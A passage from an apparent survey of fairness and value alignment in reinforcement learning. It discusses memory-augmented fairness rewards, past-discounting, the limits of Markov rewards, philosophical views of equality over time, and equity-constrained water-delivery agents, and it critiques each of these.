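
Alamdari and colleagues make this precise with a *memory augmentation*. It consists of a finite set of possible memory contents, a starting content, and a rule μ that updates the memory m after each step:

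m_{t+1} = μ(m_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The new state is the pair (s, m), where m is the memory. For the bicycle, m starts at 0, goes up by 1 when Ana has the bicycle and goes down by 1 when Ben has it. The function f_v(s, m) = −|m| scores each moment, and its average is higher for ABAB than for AAAA. Adding m changes nothing about the bicycle or its users. A planner that maximises a discounted sum of these scores can use the standard methods for Markov decision processes. Periodic checks only require a second memory that counts the steps since the last check.

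They also prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the status function takes finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a history one step at a time. To build the memory, they run one automaton for each value side by side and store all their internal states. At any moment exactly one automaton accepts the history, which identifies the current value. Conversely, any finite memory that works can itself serve as such an automaton.

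A memory of who had the bicycle yesterday passes this test, but Ana's lead doesn't, because it could grow without limit. Over 100 days, though, her lead stays between −100 and 100, and Alamdari and colleagues note that in practice an agent may not run long enough for unbounded growth to matter.

The reply succeeds, but it makes the state-level approach less distinctive. A designer can always put the entire history into the state, and then any score for a trajectory is also a score for its last state, so the claim that fairness is a property of states becomes trivially true. The useful question is how little of that history an agent needs to remember to judge fairness correctly.

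### Learning with imagined pasts

Memory makes learning slower, because an agent that has learned what to do when Ana leads by 2 hasn't yet learned what to do when she leads by 3. Alamdari and colleagues address this with an algorithm called FairQCM. It builds on Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the expected return from taking action a in state x. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

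r + γ max_{a′} Q(x′, a′),

where r is the reward just received and x′ is the next state.

FairQCM performs this update for the real step and also for imagined copies of it with different memories. Because the designer knows the update rule μ and the scoring function, and memory doesn't affect how the rest of the world behaves, one real step with Ana leading by 2 also shows what would have happened if she had led by 3. The algorithm has to choose the imagined memories before it observes the outcome, because if it added imagined memories only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning. Under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the version that stores its estimates in a table converges to the optimal values.

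Alamdari and colleagues first tested a neural-network version in a simulated doughnut shop. At each of 100 steps, the shop bakes one doughnut, and each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. The server picks a customer, and the doughnut goes to waste if that customer is absent. The reward is the sum of log(doughnuts received + 1) over the customers, a form of Nash welfare, or 0 if the server wastes the doughnut. For each real experience, FairQCM adds as many as 32 imagined ones, in which every customer has already received one or two more doughnuts than in reality.

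Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes, FairQCM accumulated a higher score than agents that stored the full totals, stored each total minus the smallest, or reset their memory whenever everyone's totals were equal. It also beat a recurrent network, which learns its own summary of the past. The recurrent network did better than some of the hand-designed memories and learned sooner not to waste doughnuts.

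It is hard to tell how much of FairQCM's advantage comes from fairness, because the score also rewards handing out more doughnuts. If the shop gives each customer 20, the last step scores 15.2. Giving out 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 scores 14.9, although one customer gets three times as many as another, while wasting 20 doughnuts and dividing the rest equally scores 14.2. An agent that wastes less can therefore beat one that shares more evenly. FairQCM also trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the agents with hand-designed memories, so the result shows that it needs fewer real steps, but not that it needs less computation.

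The second test simulates a bank with four loan applicants in two groups. Members of group A start with a 50% chance of repaying and members of group B with a 90% chance. An episode lasts 40 steps, each applicant asks for a loan with probability 0.9 at each step, and the bank grants one loan per step. The reward is the negative of the difference between the two groups' loan totals so far. The bank gets a penalty of 400 if it ends with a profit margin below 10%, and a penalty of 40 for each loan to someone who didn't apply. All the methods learned to reach the profit target, and FairQCM again had the best fairness score.

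This score counts a loan as a benefit whether or not the borrower repays it. In the simulation, a default lowers the borrower's chance of repaying the next loan by 0.1, down to a minimum of 0.2. About half of the first loans to group A would therefore leave the borrower worse off. Keeping a record of every loan doesn't fix this, because the number of loans is a poor measure of benefit.

### What should an agent forget?

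*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) examines how much memory an agent needs to keep a complete record of what each person has gained. If each person can gain up to 1 unit per step and totals are rounded to whole units, a run of 10,000 steps needs about 10,000 levels per person. These multiply across people, so ten people would need about 10,000¹⁰ combinations. Storing averages instead keeps the stored values small, but the agent then also has to remember how many steps have passed, and that number, like a running total, has no upper limit.

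They propose letting the past fade:

Z_t = γ_p Z_{t−1} + u_t.

Here u_t is what a person gains at step t, Z_t is the remembered total, and γ_p is a discount factor for the past. If γ_p is below 1, Z_t cannot exceed the largest possible gain divided by 1 − γ_p. With γ_p = 0.99, this bound gives 100 levels per person in the example, however long the run lasts. An event then loses half its weight after about 69 steps, compared with fewer than 7 when γ_p = 0.9.

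In Kumar and Yeoh's experiment, an agent distributes two indivisible resources per step among ten people. Most people's need for a resource is a random number between 0 and 1, but two privileged people always have needs between 0.8 and 1, so an agent that only maximises immediate benefit will keep favouring them. Kumar and Yeoh trained agents for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and rewarded them mainly for increasing either the Nash welfare or the minimum of the remembered totals. Agents with complete records did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than agents with no memory. Agents with fading memories kept inequality low at every length. A γ_p of 0.9 was enough with Nash welfare, but the minimum, which gives less frequent feedback, required 0.99.

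Complete records may have failed partly because of how the agent stores them. Alamdari and colleagues describe a memory that subtracts the smallest total from everyone's, which would also keep the numbers small as long as the agent treats people roughly equally. Kumar and Yeoh's comparison doesn't include it.

They also give an ethical argument for forgetting. Suppose Alice is the only participant for ten steps and receives one unit at each, and then Bob joins. An agent that keeps a complete record and always helps the person with the lower total will give Bob the next ten units. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob. With γ_p = 0.9, Bob catches up after five units.

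Five is a compromise between ten and none, but the discount doesn't address the reason for the complaint. Alice's early units shouldn't count against her, because Bob wasn't there yet, and this would be true even if he had joined the next day. Recording when each person joined would handle the case directly. Discounting also reduces the penalty for an agent that did deprive Bob of his share for ten steps. Kumar and Yeoh support discounting with psychological evidence that people care less about distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. That evidence describes how people judge, and someone still waiting for redress may not accept those judgments. Kumar and Yeoh also say that a complete record is especially relevant in areas such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where past disparities are crucial.

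### A limit on Markov rewards

A designer cannot always avoid memory by finding a cleverer reward on the original states, because sometimes no suitable reward exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. Each can specify tasks that no Markov reward can express, even if the reward may depend on the action and the next state as well as the present one.

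One of their examples fits the bicycle. Let the state be just the day, 1 or 2, and let R(1, A) be the reward for giving the bicycle to Ana on day 1. The designer wants both AB and BA to beat both AA and BB. For AB to beat AA,

R(1, A) + γR(2, B) > R(1, A) + γR(2, A),

so R(2, B) must be greater than R(2, A). For BA to beat BB,

R(1, B) + γR(2, A) > R(1, B) + γR(2, B),

so R(2, A) must be greater than R(2, B). Both can't be true. The reward on day 2 would have to depend on who had the bicycle on day 1, and the state doesn't record that. One extra bit of memory splits day 2 into two states and removes the contradiction.

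Another example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markov reward can express this rule. A Markov reward determines a set of best actions for each state, and any policy that picks from these sets is optimal. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then going north in some squares and east in others is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

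Such tasks are easy to find. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A designer who can list the acceptable policies could use it to find out whether the state needs more memory. The result holds only for the environments the designer checked, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

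Some counterexamples are less troubling than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes cases like the bicycle from one in which two policies differ only in what they do in a state that neither reaches. It seems to matter little that a reward can't prefer one of those policies to the other.

According to a later paper, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for rational choice between gambles and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. The fifth requires, roughly, that putting the same first step before two possible futures shrinks the difference in value between them by the factor γ, whatever that step is. Turn-taking violates this because whether it is better for Ana or Ben to go next depends on who had the previous day.

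The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can fail too. One of them, continuity, rules out values that take absolute priority over others. A designer rejects continuity if they hold that no amount of extra riding time could justify any added risk of injury, and a longer memory wouldn't remove this problem. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describe when such preferences need a reward with two or more components, which the agent compares in order, using later components only to break ties in earlier ones.

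### Equality between lives or between moments?

Philosophers disagree about whether the past should count. The traditional view is that equality concerns complete lives, so two people are equal if their lives go equally well overall, even if at every moment one or the other is much better off. McKerlie (1989), in *Equality and time*, considers alternatives, including what he calls the *simultaneous segments view*, which adds up the inequality that exists at each time. Galanis and Veneziani, in *Equality of when?*, compare these two with a third view, on which people should be equally well off at each stage of life, so that one person's childhood should be as good as another's. They point out that the choice of view affects both which distribution is ideal and how to measure inequality.

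The case against judging fairness by complete lives comes from societies in which people change places. If half the population lives in luxury while the other half serves it, and they swap after thirty years, everyone's life is equally good overall, yet for sixty years some people live far worse than their neighbours. Temkin also argued against looking only at whole lives. *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003) finds his case decisive and proposes comparing the best part of one person's life with the best part of another's, the second best with the second best, and so on.

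The following table shows how the four views judge three pairs of lives, each divided into two halves.

| Well-being in each half | Complete lives | Simultaneous | Same stage | Same rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 10, 1; Ben 1, 10 | Equal | Unequal | Unequal | Equal |
| Ana 10, 1; Ben 6, 5 | Equal | Unequal | Unequal | Unequal |
| Both 10, 1, but Ben is born when Ana's second half begins | Equal | Unequal | Equal | Equal |

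Averaging the bicycle's daily scores, which looked like a mistake at the start of this section, is a numerical version of the simultaneous segments view. Long-term fairness resembles the complete lives view, at least if a life's well-being is a simple total. Neither seems right for every good. Few people mind waiting a day for a bicycle, but someone who needs insulin and has none in March is not helped by getting an equal total over the year. The simultaneous segments view, on the other hand, never compensates anyone for the past. If Ana had the better first half, she and Ben get equal shares in the second half under this view, and Ben never catches up.

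Changing places may be objectionable because some people are badly off now, not because of the inequality itself. McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, argues that both equality and priority for the worse off can apply to people at particular times, but that this is easier to defend for priority. This suggests scoring present need and past shares separately. A low score on present need would then call for help today, whatever the totals are.

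### Diamond's coin

In the bicycle example, a long enough memory recovers everything that matters, but for one kind of fairness even a complete record of what happened is not enough. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which implied that society gains nothing by using a lottery to choose between equally good outcomes. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ana and Ben, with equal need and an equal claim to it. The hospital can give the kidney to Ana outright or toss a coin. Many people agree with Diamond that tossing a coin is fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

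Let k be the score of a state in which one patient has the kidney, whichever patient it is. Giving it to Ana scores k, and tossing the coin scores ½k + ½k = k. Any method that scores outcomes and weights them by probability gives both options the same score. This includes Alamdari and colleagues' fairness score for policies, which is the expected score of the trajectories.

A common reply is to include the procedure in the description of the outcome, so that "Ana gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ana gets the kidney because the surgeon likes her" are different states. If the toss is an action in the model, this just adds another memory to the state. But an agent's policy can also be random, choosing Ana or Ben with equal probability, and then the trajectory contains only the choice it made. The same trajectory could have come from an agent that would never have chosen Ben. *On the Limitations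 of Markovian Rewards* points out that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. For the same reason, none can make an even chance for Ana and Ben better than both always choosing Ana and always choosing Ben. Even with an explicit toss, the state also has to record that the agent accepted the result, because otherwise the agent could keep tossing until Ana won.

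The designer could instead apply the equality score to people's chances. Under the coin toss, the expected shares are 0.5 each, so the score, 1 − G, is 1. If Ana gets the kidney for certain, the shares are 1 and 0, and the score is 0.5. This captures Diamond's judgement, but the designer needs to know the policy as well as the trajectory.

Equal chances aren't enough, though. Ana and Ben could toss a coin once and let the winner keep the bicycle for a year, or they could toss every morning. Either way, each gets the bicycle for half the days on average, but a single toss leaves one person with 365 days and the other with none, while daily tosses usually leave each within about 20 days of half. If they toss once to decide who goes first and then alternate days, they have equal chances of getting the extra day and their totals never differ by more than one.

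## What happens when an agent plans by an equity score?

Two studies from Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid make the two-village example more like a real drought. *On admissible behaviours for goal-oriented decision-making of value-aware agents* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2023) asks which plans an agent should rule out, however well they score overall. In 2024, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let the villagers use water and trained an agent to keep supplying them with no fixed end date.

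### Which plans are admissible?

A plan can have a high mean and still leave a village without water on Tuesday, and a surplus on Wednesday doesn't make up for that. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that the law requires equitable distribution at all times during a drought, not just on average. They therefore first decide which plans are admissible, then look for the one with the highest mean among them. They define three conditions, where t is the state an action leads to and t′ is any state the agent could have reached in the same step.

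- The *local rule* requires every action to lead to the best available next state: f_v(t) = max f_v(t′).
- The *ε-local rule* allows each action to fall short of the best by up to ε: f_v(t) ≥ max f_v(t′) − ε.
- The *τ floor* requires f_v(t) ≥ τ for every state the plan reaches.

In the two-village example, the stocks after day 1 are 40 / 20. The next delivery can make them 40 / 40, which scores 1.00, or 60 / 20, which scores 0.33. The local rule allows only 40 / 40, and the two-and-two plan is allowed only if ε is at least 0.67. The earlier floor of 0.4 excludes some of the sixteen plans, but a floor of 0.6 excludes all of them, because the first delivery always leaves one village with twice as much as the other. The local rule never excludes every plan, because one of the available next states is always the best.

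The local rule can't guarantee equity at all times, because it admits the least bad next state even when every available one is bad. The ε-local rule guarantees even less, because it allows a new loss at every step. Even if the best action would always keep the score unchanged, an agent with ε = 0.1 could go from 1.0 to 0.6 in four admissible steps, unless a floor on the score stops it.

### When is the best next step also the best plan?

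The local rule takes little compute and is easy to defend, because an operator can tell any villager that no other delivery would have left things more equal. But the best delivery at one step can lead to a bad position later.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that this conflict did not arise in the 2023 setting when the equity function satisfied the Pigou-Dalton principle, which holds that a transfer from richer to poorer reduces inequality. In those cases, the plans that the local rule allows also have the highest overall score.

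In the two-village example, the four plans that tie for the highest mean, 0.83, are exactly the four that the local rule allows. The same holds for any number of equally large villages if all loads are the same size, nobody uses water and the truck can reach every village each day. Always serving the village with the least then gives the most equal split possible after each delivery, because moving loads from richer villages to poorer ones can turn any other split of the same loads into this one. Every formula that satisfies the principle therefore gives this plan the top score on each day, so no other plan can have a better mean.

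Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for other functions or in more complex environments. Suppose one delivery scores 0.80 today but sends the truck down a one-way road, which limits it to 0.50 on each of the next two days. Another scores 0.75 today and allows 0.90 on each of the next two days. The local rule requires the first delivery, whose mean score over the three days is 0.60. With ε = 0.1, the agent may choose the second, whose mean is 0.85.

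### Four villages and one truck

The 2024 simulation has one reservoir, four villages and a truck that holds 60,000 litres. Driving from one place to the next takes about an hour, and some roads are one-way. The truck may return to the reservoir only when it is empty, and it always refills completely there. It has to unload everything it carries when it reaches a village with no road to another village.

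People use more water when they have more of it:

| Village | Inhabitants | Low use (litres per person per hour) | High use (litres per person per hour) | Stock above which use is high (litres per person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 4 | 100 | 350 |
| 1 | 260 | 3.5 | 9 | 250 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 50 | 350 |
| 3 | 1,050 | 3.5 | 16 | 100 |

Village 0's high figure reflects irrigation. The Spanish regulation that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite sets a minimum objective of 100 litres per person per day. When stocks are low, each simulated villager uses 3.5 litres an hour, or 84 litres a day, which is below this minimum even if the tanks aren't empty.

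A state's score is f(s) = 1 − G, where G is the Gini index of a list with one entry for each of the 2,335 inhabitants. Each entry is the stock per person in that inhabitant's village. Because the list has one entry per person, not per village, Village 0 makes up about 1% of it.

An action consists of a destination and an amount to unload, in multiples of 15,000 litres. The smallest delivery therefore adds 600 litres per person in Village 0, but only about 14 in Village 3.

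The agent learns a table that estimates how good each action is in each situation. To keep the table small, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each village's stock into levels. By their printed formula, five levels of 115 litres each cover 0 to 575 litres per person. A village with 10 litres per person and one with 110 therefore fall in the same level, although one is below the figure of 100 litres and the other is above it. The equity scores still use the exact stocks.

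### Learning to keep the average high

The first learning algorithm is ε-ADQL, short for ε-local Average Double Q-Learning. The Q-learning described earlier estimates a discounted sum of future rewards, but ε-ADQL aims for the highest long-run mean reward, so it doesn't discount. An undiscounted sum over an endless run would be infinite, so the agent subtracts r̂, its current estimate of the average reward, from every reward. If r̂ is 0.80 and a delivery leads to scores of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.90 before scores return to average, the delivery is worth −0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = +0.10.

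"Double" refers to the two tables, Q and Q′. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is often too high. The usual remedy is to pick the best next action with one table and take its estimated worth from the other.

Training works as follows.

1. Start an episode with a random stock of 0 to 600 litres per person in each village.
2. Work out which actions are ε-local in the present state s. With probability p, take any available action at random, even one that isn't ε-local. Otherwise, take the ε-local action a with the highest Q(s, a) + Q′(s, a). Over the course of training, p falls from 0.3 to 0.
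3. Observe the new state s′ and the reward r = f(s′).
4. Pick one table at random to update. Call it Q₁ and the other Q₂.
5. Compute the error δ = r − r̂ + Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a), where a* is the best ε-local action in s′.
6. Add 0.03δ to Q₁(s, a) and 0.01δ to r̂.
7. Continue until the truck has delivered 1,440,000 litres, then start the next episode. Training lasts 30,000 episodes.

The printed listing overwrites the table entry with αδ, where α is 0.03, instead of adding αδ to it, which is probably a slip. It also uses Q₂ both to pick a* and to estimate its value, which would remove the protection against overestimates. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that double Q-learning isn't critical and that ordinary Q-learning would work too.

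### A penalty that adjusts itself

The second algorithm, ε-CADQL (the C stands for "constrained"), adds the τ floor by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the new state scores below τ. It can't forbid actions that lead below the floor, because from a very unequal state every available action may do so.

The penalty starts at 0, which lets the agent explore freely at first. After each episode, the algorithm updates it:

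λ ← min{ λ + 0.0003 × C, R̂ / V̂ }.

C is the number of violations in the episode. R̂ is a slowly changing estimate of the mean score before penalties, and V̂ is a similar estimate of the share of steps that end below the floor. If R̂ is 0.80 and V̂ is 0.05, λ can't exceed 16. At that cap, a typical trajectory scores 0.80 − 16 × 0.05 = 0. A trajectory with the same mean scores above zero if it has fewer violations and below zero if it has more.

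The agent can prefer a trajectory that violates the floor to one that doesn't, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that it is guaranteed to prefer trajectories without violations, whatever their equity scores. A trajectory with a mean of 0.95 that violates the floor in 1% of its steps gets 0.95 − 0.16 = 0.79, while one with a mean of 0.72 and no violations gets 0.72. λ would have to be above 23 to reverse the order. The penalty also doesn't depend on how serious a violation is, so a score of 0.69 incurs the same penalty as a score of 0.10.

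### Better averages, mixed results on the floor

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and τ to 0.7. They first tested each method from a single starting state. In that state, the truck was full and at the reservoir, and Villages 0 to 3 had stocks of 0, 300, 200 and 200 litres per person. Each run lasted until the truck had delivered 3,000,000 litres, which is fifty full loads.

| Method | Mean equity | Falls below the floor |
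|---|---|---|
| Local rule | 0.71 | Many times |
| ε-ADQL | 0.842 | Once |
| ε-CADQL | 0.812 | Never |

The starting state scores 0.94, so the local rule made the distribution much less equal. Village 1 ended up with too much water. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect this is because many roads lead through it, which often forces the truck to unload there. Both learned policies avoided most of the decline by accepting slightly worse states on the way to better ones. Mean equity was 0.03 lower under ε-CADQL than under ε-ADQL because ε-CADQL respected the floor throughout.

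The next test used 1,000 random starting states and added a policy called ADQL, trained with the same algorithm as ε-ADQL but with ε = 1, which allows every action because scores lie between 0 and 1. The test applied the same ε-local rule to ADQL as to the other policies. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then repeated the test with ε cut to 0.01, without retraining any policies.

| Policy | Mean equity, ε = 0.1 | Steps below the floor, ε = 0.1 | Mean equity, ε = 0.01 | Steps below the floor, ε = 0.01 |
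|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADQL | 0.86 | 3.65% | Below 0.81 | At least 18% |
| ε-ADQL | About 0.82 | About 5.6% | Below 0.81 | At least 18% |
| ε-CADQL | About 0.82 | About 5.6% | 0.84 | 3.56% |

With the tolerance used in training, the plain method beat both proposals on both measures. ε-CADQL led only after the tolerance was cut. That result is still useful, because an authority might tighten the rules after the agent has been trained, and the other two policies performed badly when this happened. But an authority free to choose ε would do better with ADQL at 0.1, which has a higher mean than ε-CADQL at 0.01 and almost the same share of violations.

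The results also suggest that training did not find the best policies. Every plan that is admissible at ε = 0.01 is also admissible at ε = 0.1, so the best policy at 0.1 can't be worse than the best one at 0.01. Yet ε-CADQL did better on both measures at 0.01. ADQL's lead over ε-ADQL also suggests that training missed better policies, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that ADQL did better because it explored more of the possible states. With one trained policy per method, luck in training could also explain part of the differences.

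Some violations were probably unavoidable. Villages 2 and 3 have almost nine-tenths of the population. If we ignore the other two villages and treat these as equally large, the score is below 0.7 whenever one village has less than a quarter of the other's stock. With stocks drawn at random between 0 and 600, this happens in a quarter of starting states, and a single delivery may not be enough to correct it.

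### Why did the smallest village get no water?

Under the local rule, which was supposed to protect equity at every moment, the truck never visited Village 0. The village had started with no water, and fifty loads take at least 99 hours to deliver, so its 25 inhabitants went without water for more than four days.

For example, suppose the villages have 0, 300, 200 and 150 litres per person and consume none of it during the delivery.

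| Delivery | Stocks afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 300 / 200 / 150 | 0.872 |
| 15,000 litres to Village 0 | 600 / 300 / 200 / 150 | 0.864 |
| 15,000 litres to Village 3 | 0 / 300 / 200 / 164 | 0.894 |

Supplying the village that has no water lowers the equity score, because what most people have is closer to 0 than to 600 litres. Supplying Village 3 brings 1,050 people closer to what the rest have.

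Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the same two reasons, the greater effect of serving populous villages and the oversized delivery. They add that the local rule doesn't account for later consumption. Village 0 uses 100 litres per person per hour as long as its stock is above 350, so its stock falls from 600 to 300 in three hours. If everyone else has 200 litres throughout, the score is 0.989 while Village 0 is empty, 0.979 right after the delivery and 0.995 three hours later. The temporary loss of 0.01 is well within a tolerance of 0.1, so the ε-local rule permits the visit. The ε-CADQL policy did bring water to all four villages.

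The size of the deliveries partly explains this. In the situation shown in the table, delivering 5,000 litres to Village 0 would raise the score to 0.882, while delivering the same amount to Village 3 would raise it to 0.879. With smaller deliveries, the local rule would sometimes have sent the truck to Village 0.

### What the floor doesn't protect

The score barely registers whether Village 0 has water. If it has none, the score of the whole state is

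f(s) = (2,310 / 2,335) × f(the other three villages) = 0.989 × f(the other three villages).

Leaving the 25 people in Village 0 with no water lowers the score by about 1%, no matter how long the shortage lasts. If the other 2,310 people all have the same amount, the state scores 0.989, well above the floor of 0.7. Giving Village 3 210 litres per person and everyone else 200 scores slightly lower, at 0.988. An agent that planned by these scores would let Village 0 run dry rather than give Village 3 5% more water than everyone else.

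The formula also explains why it is hard to tell from the mean scores in the first test whether Village 0 was supplied. The local rule scored 0.71 and ε-ADQL scored 0.842, but supplying Village 0 could account for only about 0.01 of the difference.

A floor of 0.7 would allow as many as 700 people to have no water if everyone else had equal amounts. Villages 0 and 1 could both be empty, and the score would still be 0.878. Raising the floor to 0.99 would rule out an empty Village 0, but also the harmless 5% difference. Because the Gini index does not depend on the overall amount of water, no floor rules out a shortage that everyone shares equally.

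This is a serious gap, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues introduce admissibility with the very case of people left without enough water for their basic needs. They use the figure of 100 litres to set the levels in the agent's table, but neither the reward nor the floor refers to it. A designer could add a separate condition that the stock in every village must be at least 100 litres per person:

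min(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) ≥ 100.

This is still a condition on single states, so it fits the method. It would have classified every state in the local rule's run as inadmissible. (The regulation is about daily supply, not stocks. To follow it exactly, the state would need a memory of how much water each village had received or used in the past 24 hours.)

### Putting the ethical objective first

Equity is the water agent's only objective, since the simulation doesn't penalise it for using fuel or time. Most agents also have a task, and the designer has to ensure that they don't neglect a value such as equity to complete it. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of a method for this. The method creates a learning environment in which the agent's best policy is also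 an ethical one, a step called *ethical embedding*.

The version for a single value starts with two rewards. R₀ measures progress on the agent's own task. R_v is an ethical reward that scores actions in their context, not the states they lead to. It subtracts 1 for each norm an action breaks and adds a positive amount for praiseworthy actions. The agent learns from the sum R₀ + wR_v, and the designer has to find a weight w that is large enough.

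1. Find all the policies that are optimal for at least one positive weight, and compute each one's expected total of R₀ and of R_v.
2. Pick the policy with the highest ethical total and the runner-up.
3. Calculate the weight at which these two are equally good. Any larger weight makes the most ethical policy the only optimal one.

The standard example is an agent on its way to work that finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit somebody, or carry it to a bin. Carrying it to the bin yields totals of 0.59 for the task and 0.24 for ethics. The runner-up, a policy that avoids hitting anyone but otherwise hurries, yields 1.43 and 0.12. The two are equally good when

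0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w,

which gives w = 7. With any larger weight, the agent does best by using the bin.

The guarantee holds only if the model is finite, the learner finds the optimal policy, and at least one fully ethical policy exists. It also takes the norms and the list of praiseworthy actions as given. If the designer forgets a norm, the calculation will find the correct weight for a reward that leaves that norm out.

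The weight w has the same function as λ in ε-CADQL. ε-CADQL adjusts λ as violations occur and may stop at a value that is too low, whereas ethical embedding calculates w in advance from a model of the environment. In the earlier comparison between a trajectory with a few violations and one with none, this kind of calculation would have produced the required figure of 23.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that the method can't express some conditions on a whole plan, because no reward can capture them. The requirement that Ana and Ben take turns with the bicycle is one such condition. But a designer can express the floor as a reward by penalising every step that ends below 0.7. A reward can also capture the ε-local rule, since the available alternatives depend only on the present state. The harder problem is the assumption that a fully ethical policy exists. If the villages start out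 so unequal that every possible delivery leaves the score below 0.7, no policy can respect the floor from the beginning.

The 2026 version handles several values and uses linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate it with an autonomous vehicle that has to consider safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own task). The behaviour it learns depends on how the designer ranks the three. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes the general approach, in which the designer ranks all the values, never putting achievement first, and the agent maximises the highest-ranked value before turning to the next.

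In the water problem, a designer could rank a minimum supply for everyone above equity. The truck would then go to Village 0 even though the delivery lowers the Gini-based score. But a strict ranking would also let the agent accept any amount of inequality among the other 2,310 people to end the shortage in Village 0 an hour sooner.

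## Can the scores come from people's choices or from a language model?

In the water simulation, a designer wrote the equity formula, and its scores barely reflected that 25 people had no water. People comparing two deliveries might have noticed this. A program could fit a function to such comparisons, so that nobody has to write the formula. A designer could also skip the comparisons and ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, how well each step of a plan realises a value.

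### Learning what a value means, then how much it matters

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the same Madrid group as the water studies, describes learning in two steps. A program first learns a grounding that everybody shares from experts' comparisons of trajectories, made with respect to one value at a time. It then learns each agent's value system from that agent's choices. The method therefore lets people disagree about how much sustainability matters but assumes they agree on what it is. The researchers think this assumption is realistic in fields such as medicine, but they concede that it fails in some societies. It would also fail for the two uHelp communities, which meant different things by fairness.

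For each value v, an *alignment function* A_v gives every trajectory a number, and the grounding is the list of these functions. An agent's value system ranks all trajectories, and a weighted sum represents the ranking:

A_j(τ) = w₁A₁(τ) + w₂A₂(τ) + … + w_mA_m(τ).

Here τ is a trajectory, j is the agent, and no weight is negative. In the paper's example, a driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. Efficiency is the negative of travel time, and sustainability is the negative of fuel use.

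| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted sum (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although the city route is better on the value that matters more to him. The researchers warn that such results depend on the units. Measuring fuel in units twice as large halves both sustainability scores. The sums become −4.6 and −4.8, and the same weights now favour the city. Calling one value "twice as important" as another therefore has no meaning until somebody chooses the units.

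They also assume that agents choose by their values and consider anything else only to break ties. A driver who takes the highway because it passes his mother's house would therefore seem to care about fuel use.

### From comparisons to a grounding

The researchers assume that the alignment of a trajectory is a sum of rewards, one for each step:

A_v(τ) = R_v(s₀, a₀) + R_v(s₁, a₁) + … + R_v(sₙ, aₙ).

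R_v has much the same job as the state-level function f_v, except that it can also depend on the action. To learn it, the program needs pairs of trajectories, each with a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first one is:

y = exp A_v(τ) / [ exp A_v(τ) + exp A_v(τ′) ].

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which researchers normally use for the probability that someone prefers τ to τ′. Here y is instead a fixed degree of preference, with 0.5 meaning a tie. Comparing the city route with the highway gives y = 0.57 for efficiency and y = 0.31 for sustainability.

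A neural network then guesses the reward of every step. The program adds up the guesses for each trajectory, calculates a predicted degree p with the same formula, and adjusts the network to reduce the average of

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

which is lowest when every p equals its y. (The printed algorithm has the wrong sign and would increase this error.)

An expert who gives an exact y also gives the difference between the two scores, because rearranging the formula yields log( y / (1 − y) ) = A_v(τ) − A_v(τ′). Real experts are unlikely to know y exactly, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale and using the ratings as the scores.

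That makes one point on the rating scale equal to one unit of alignment. The best and worst trajectories are 4 units apart on a scale from 1 to 5, and 9 units apart on a scale from 1 to 10. If experts rated efficiency on the longer scale and sustainability on the shorter one, the difference in scales would more than double efficiency's influence relative to sustainability. Earlier designers had to choose the distances between scores themselves, but here the questionnaire's rating scales would set them.

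### From behaviour to weights

For the second task, the program uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The grounding is fixed, so the program only has to find the agent's weights.

1. Start with arbitrary weights and compute the weighted reward of every action in every state.
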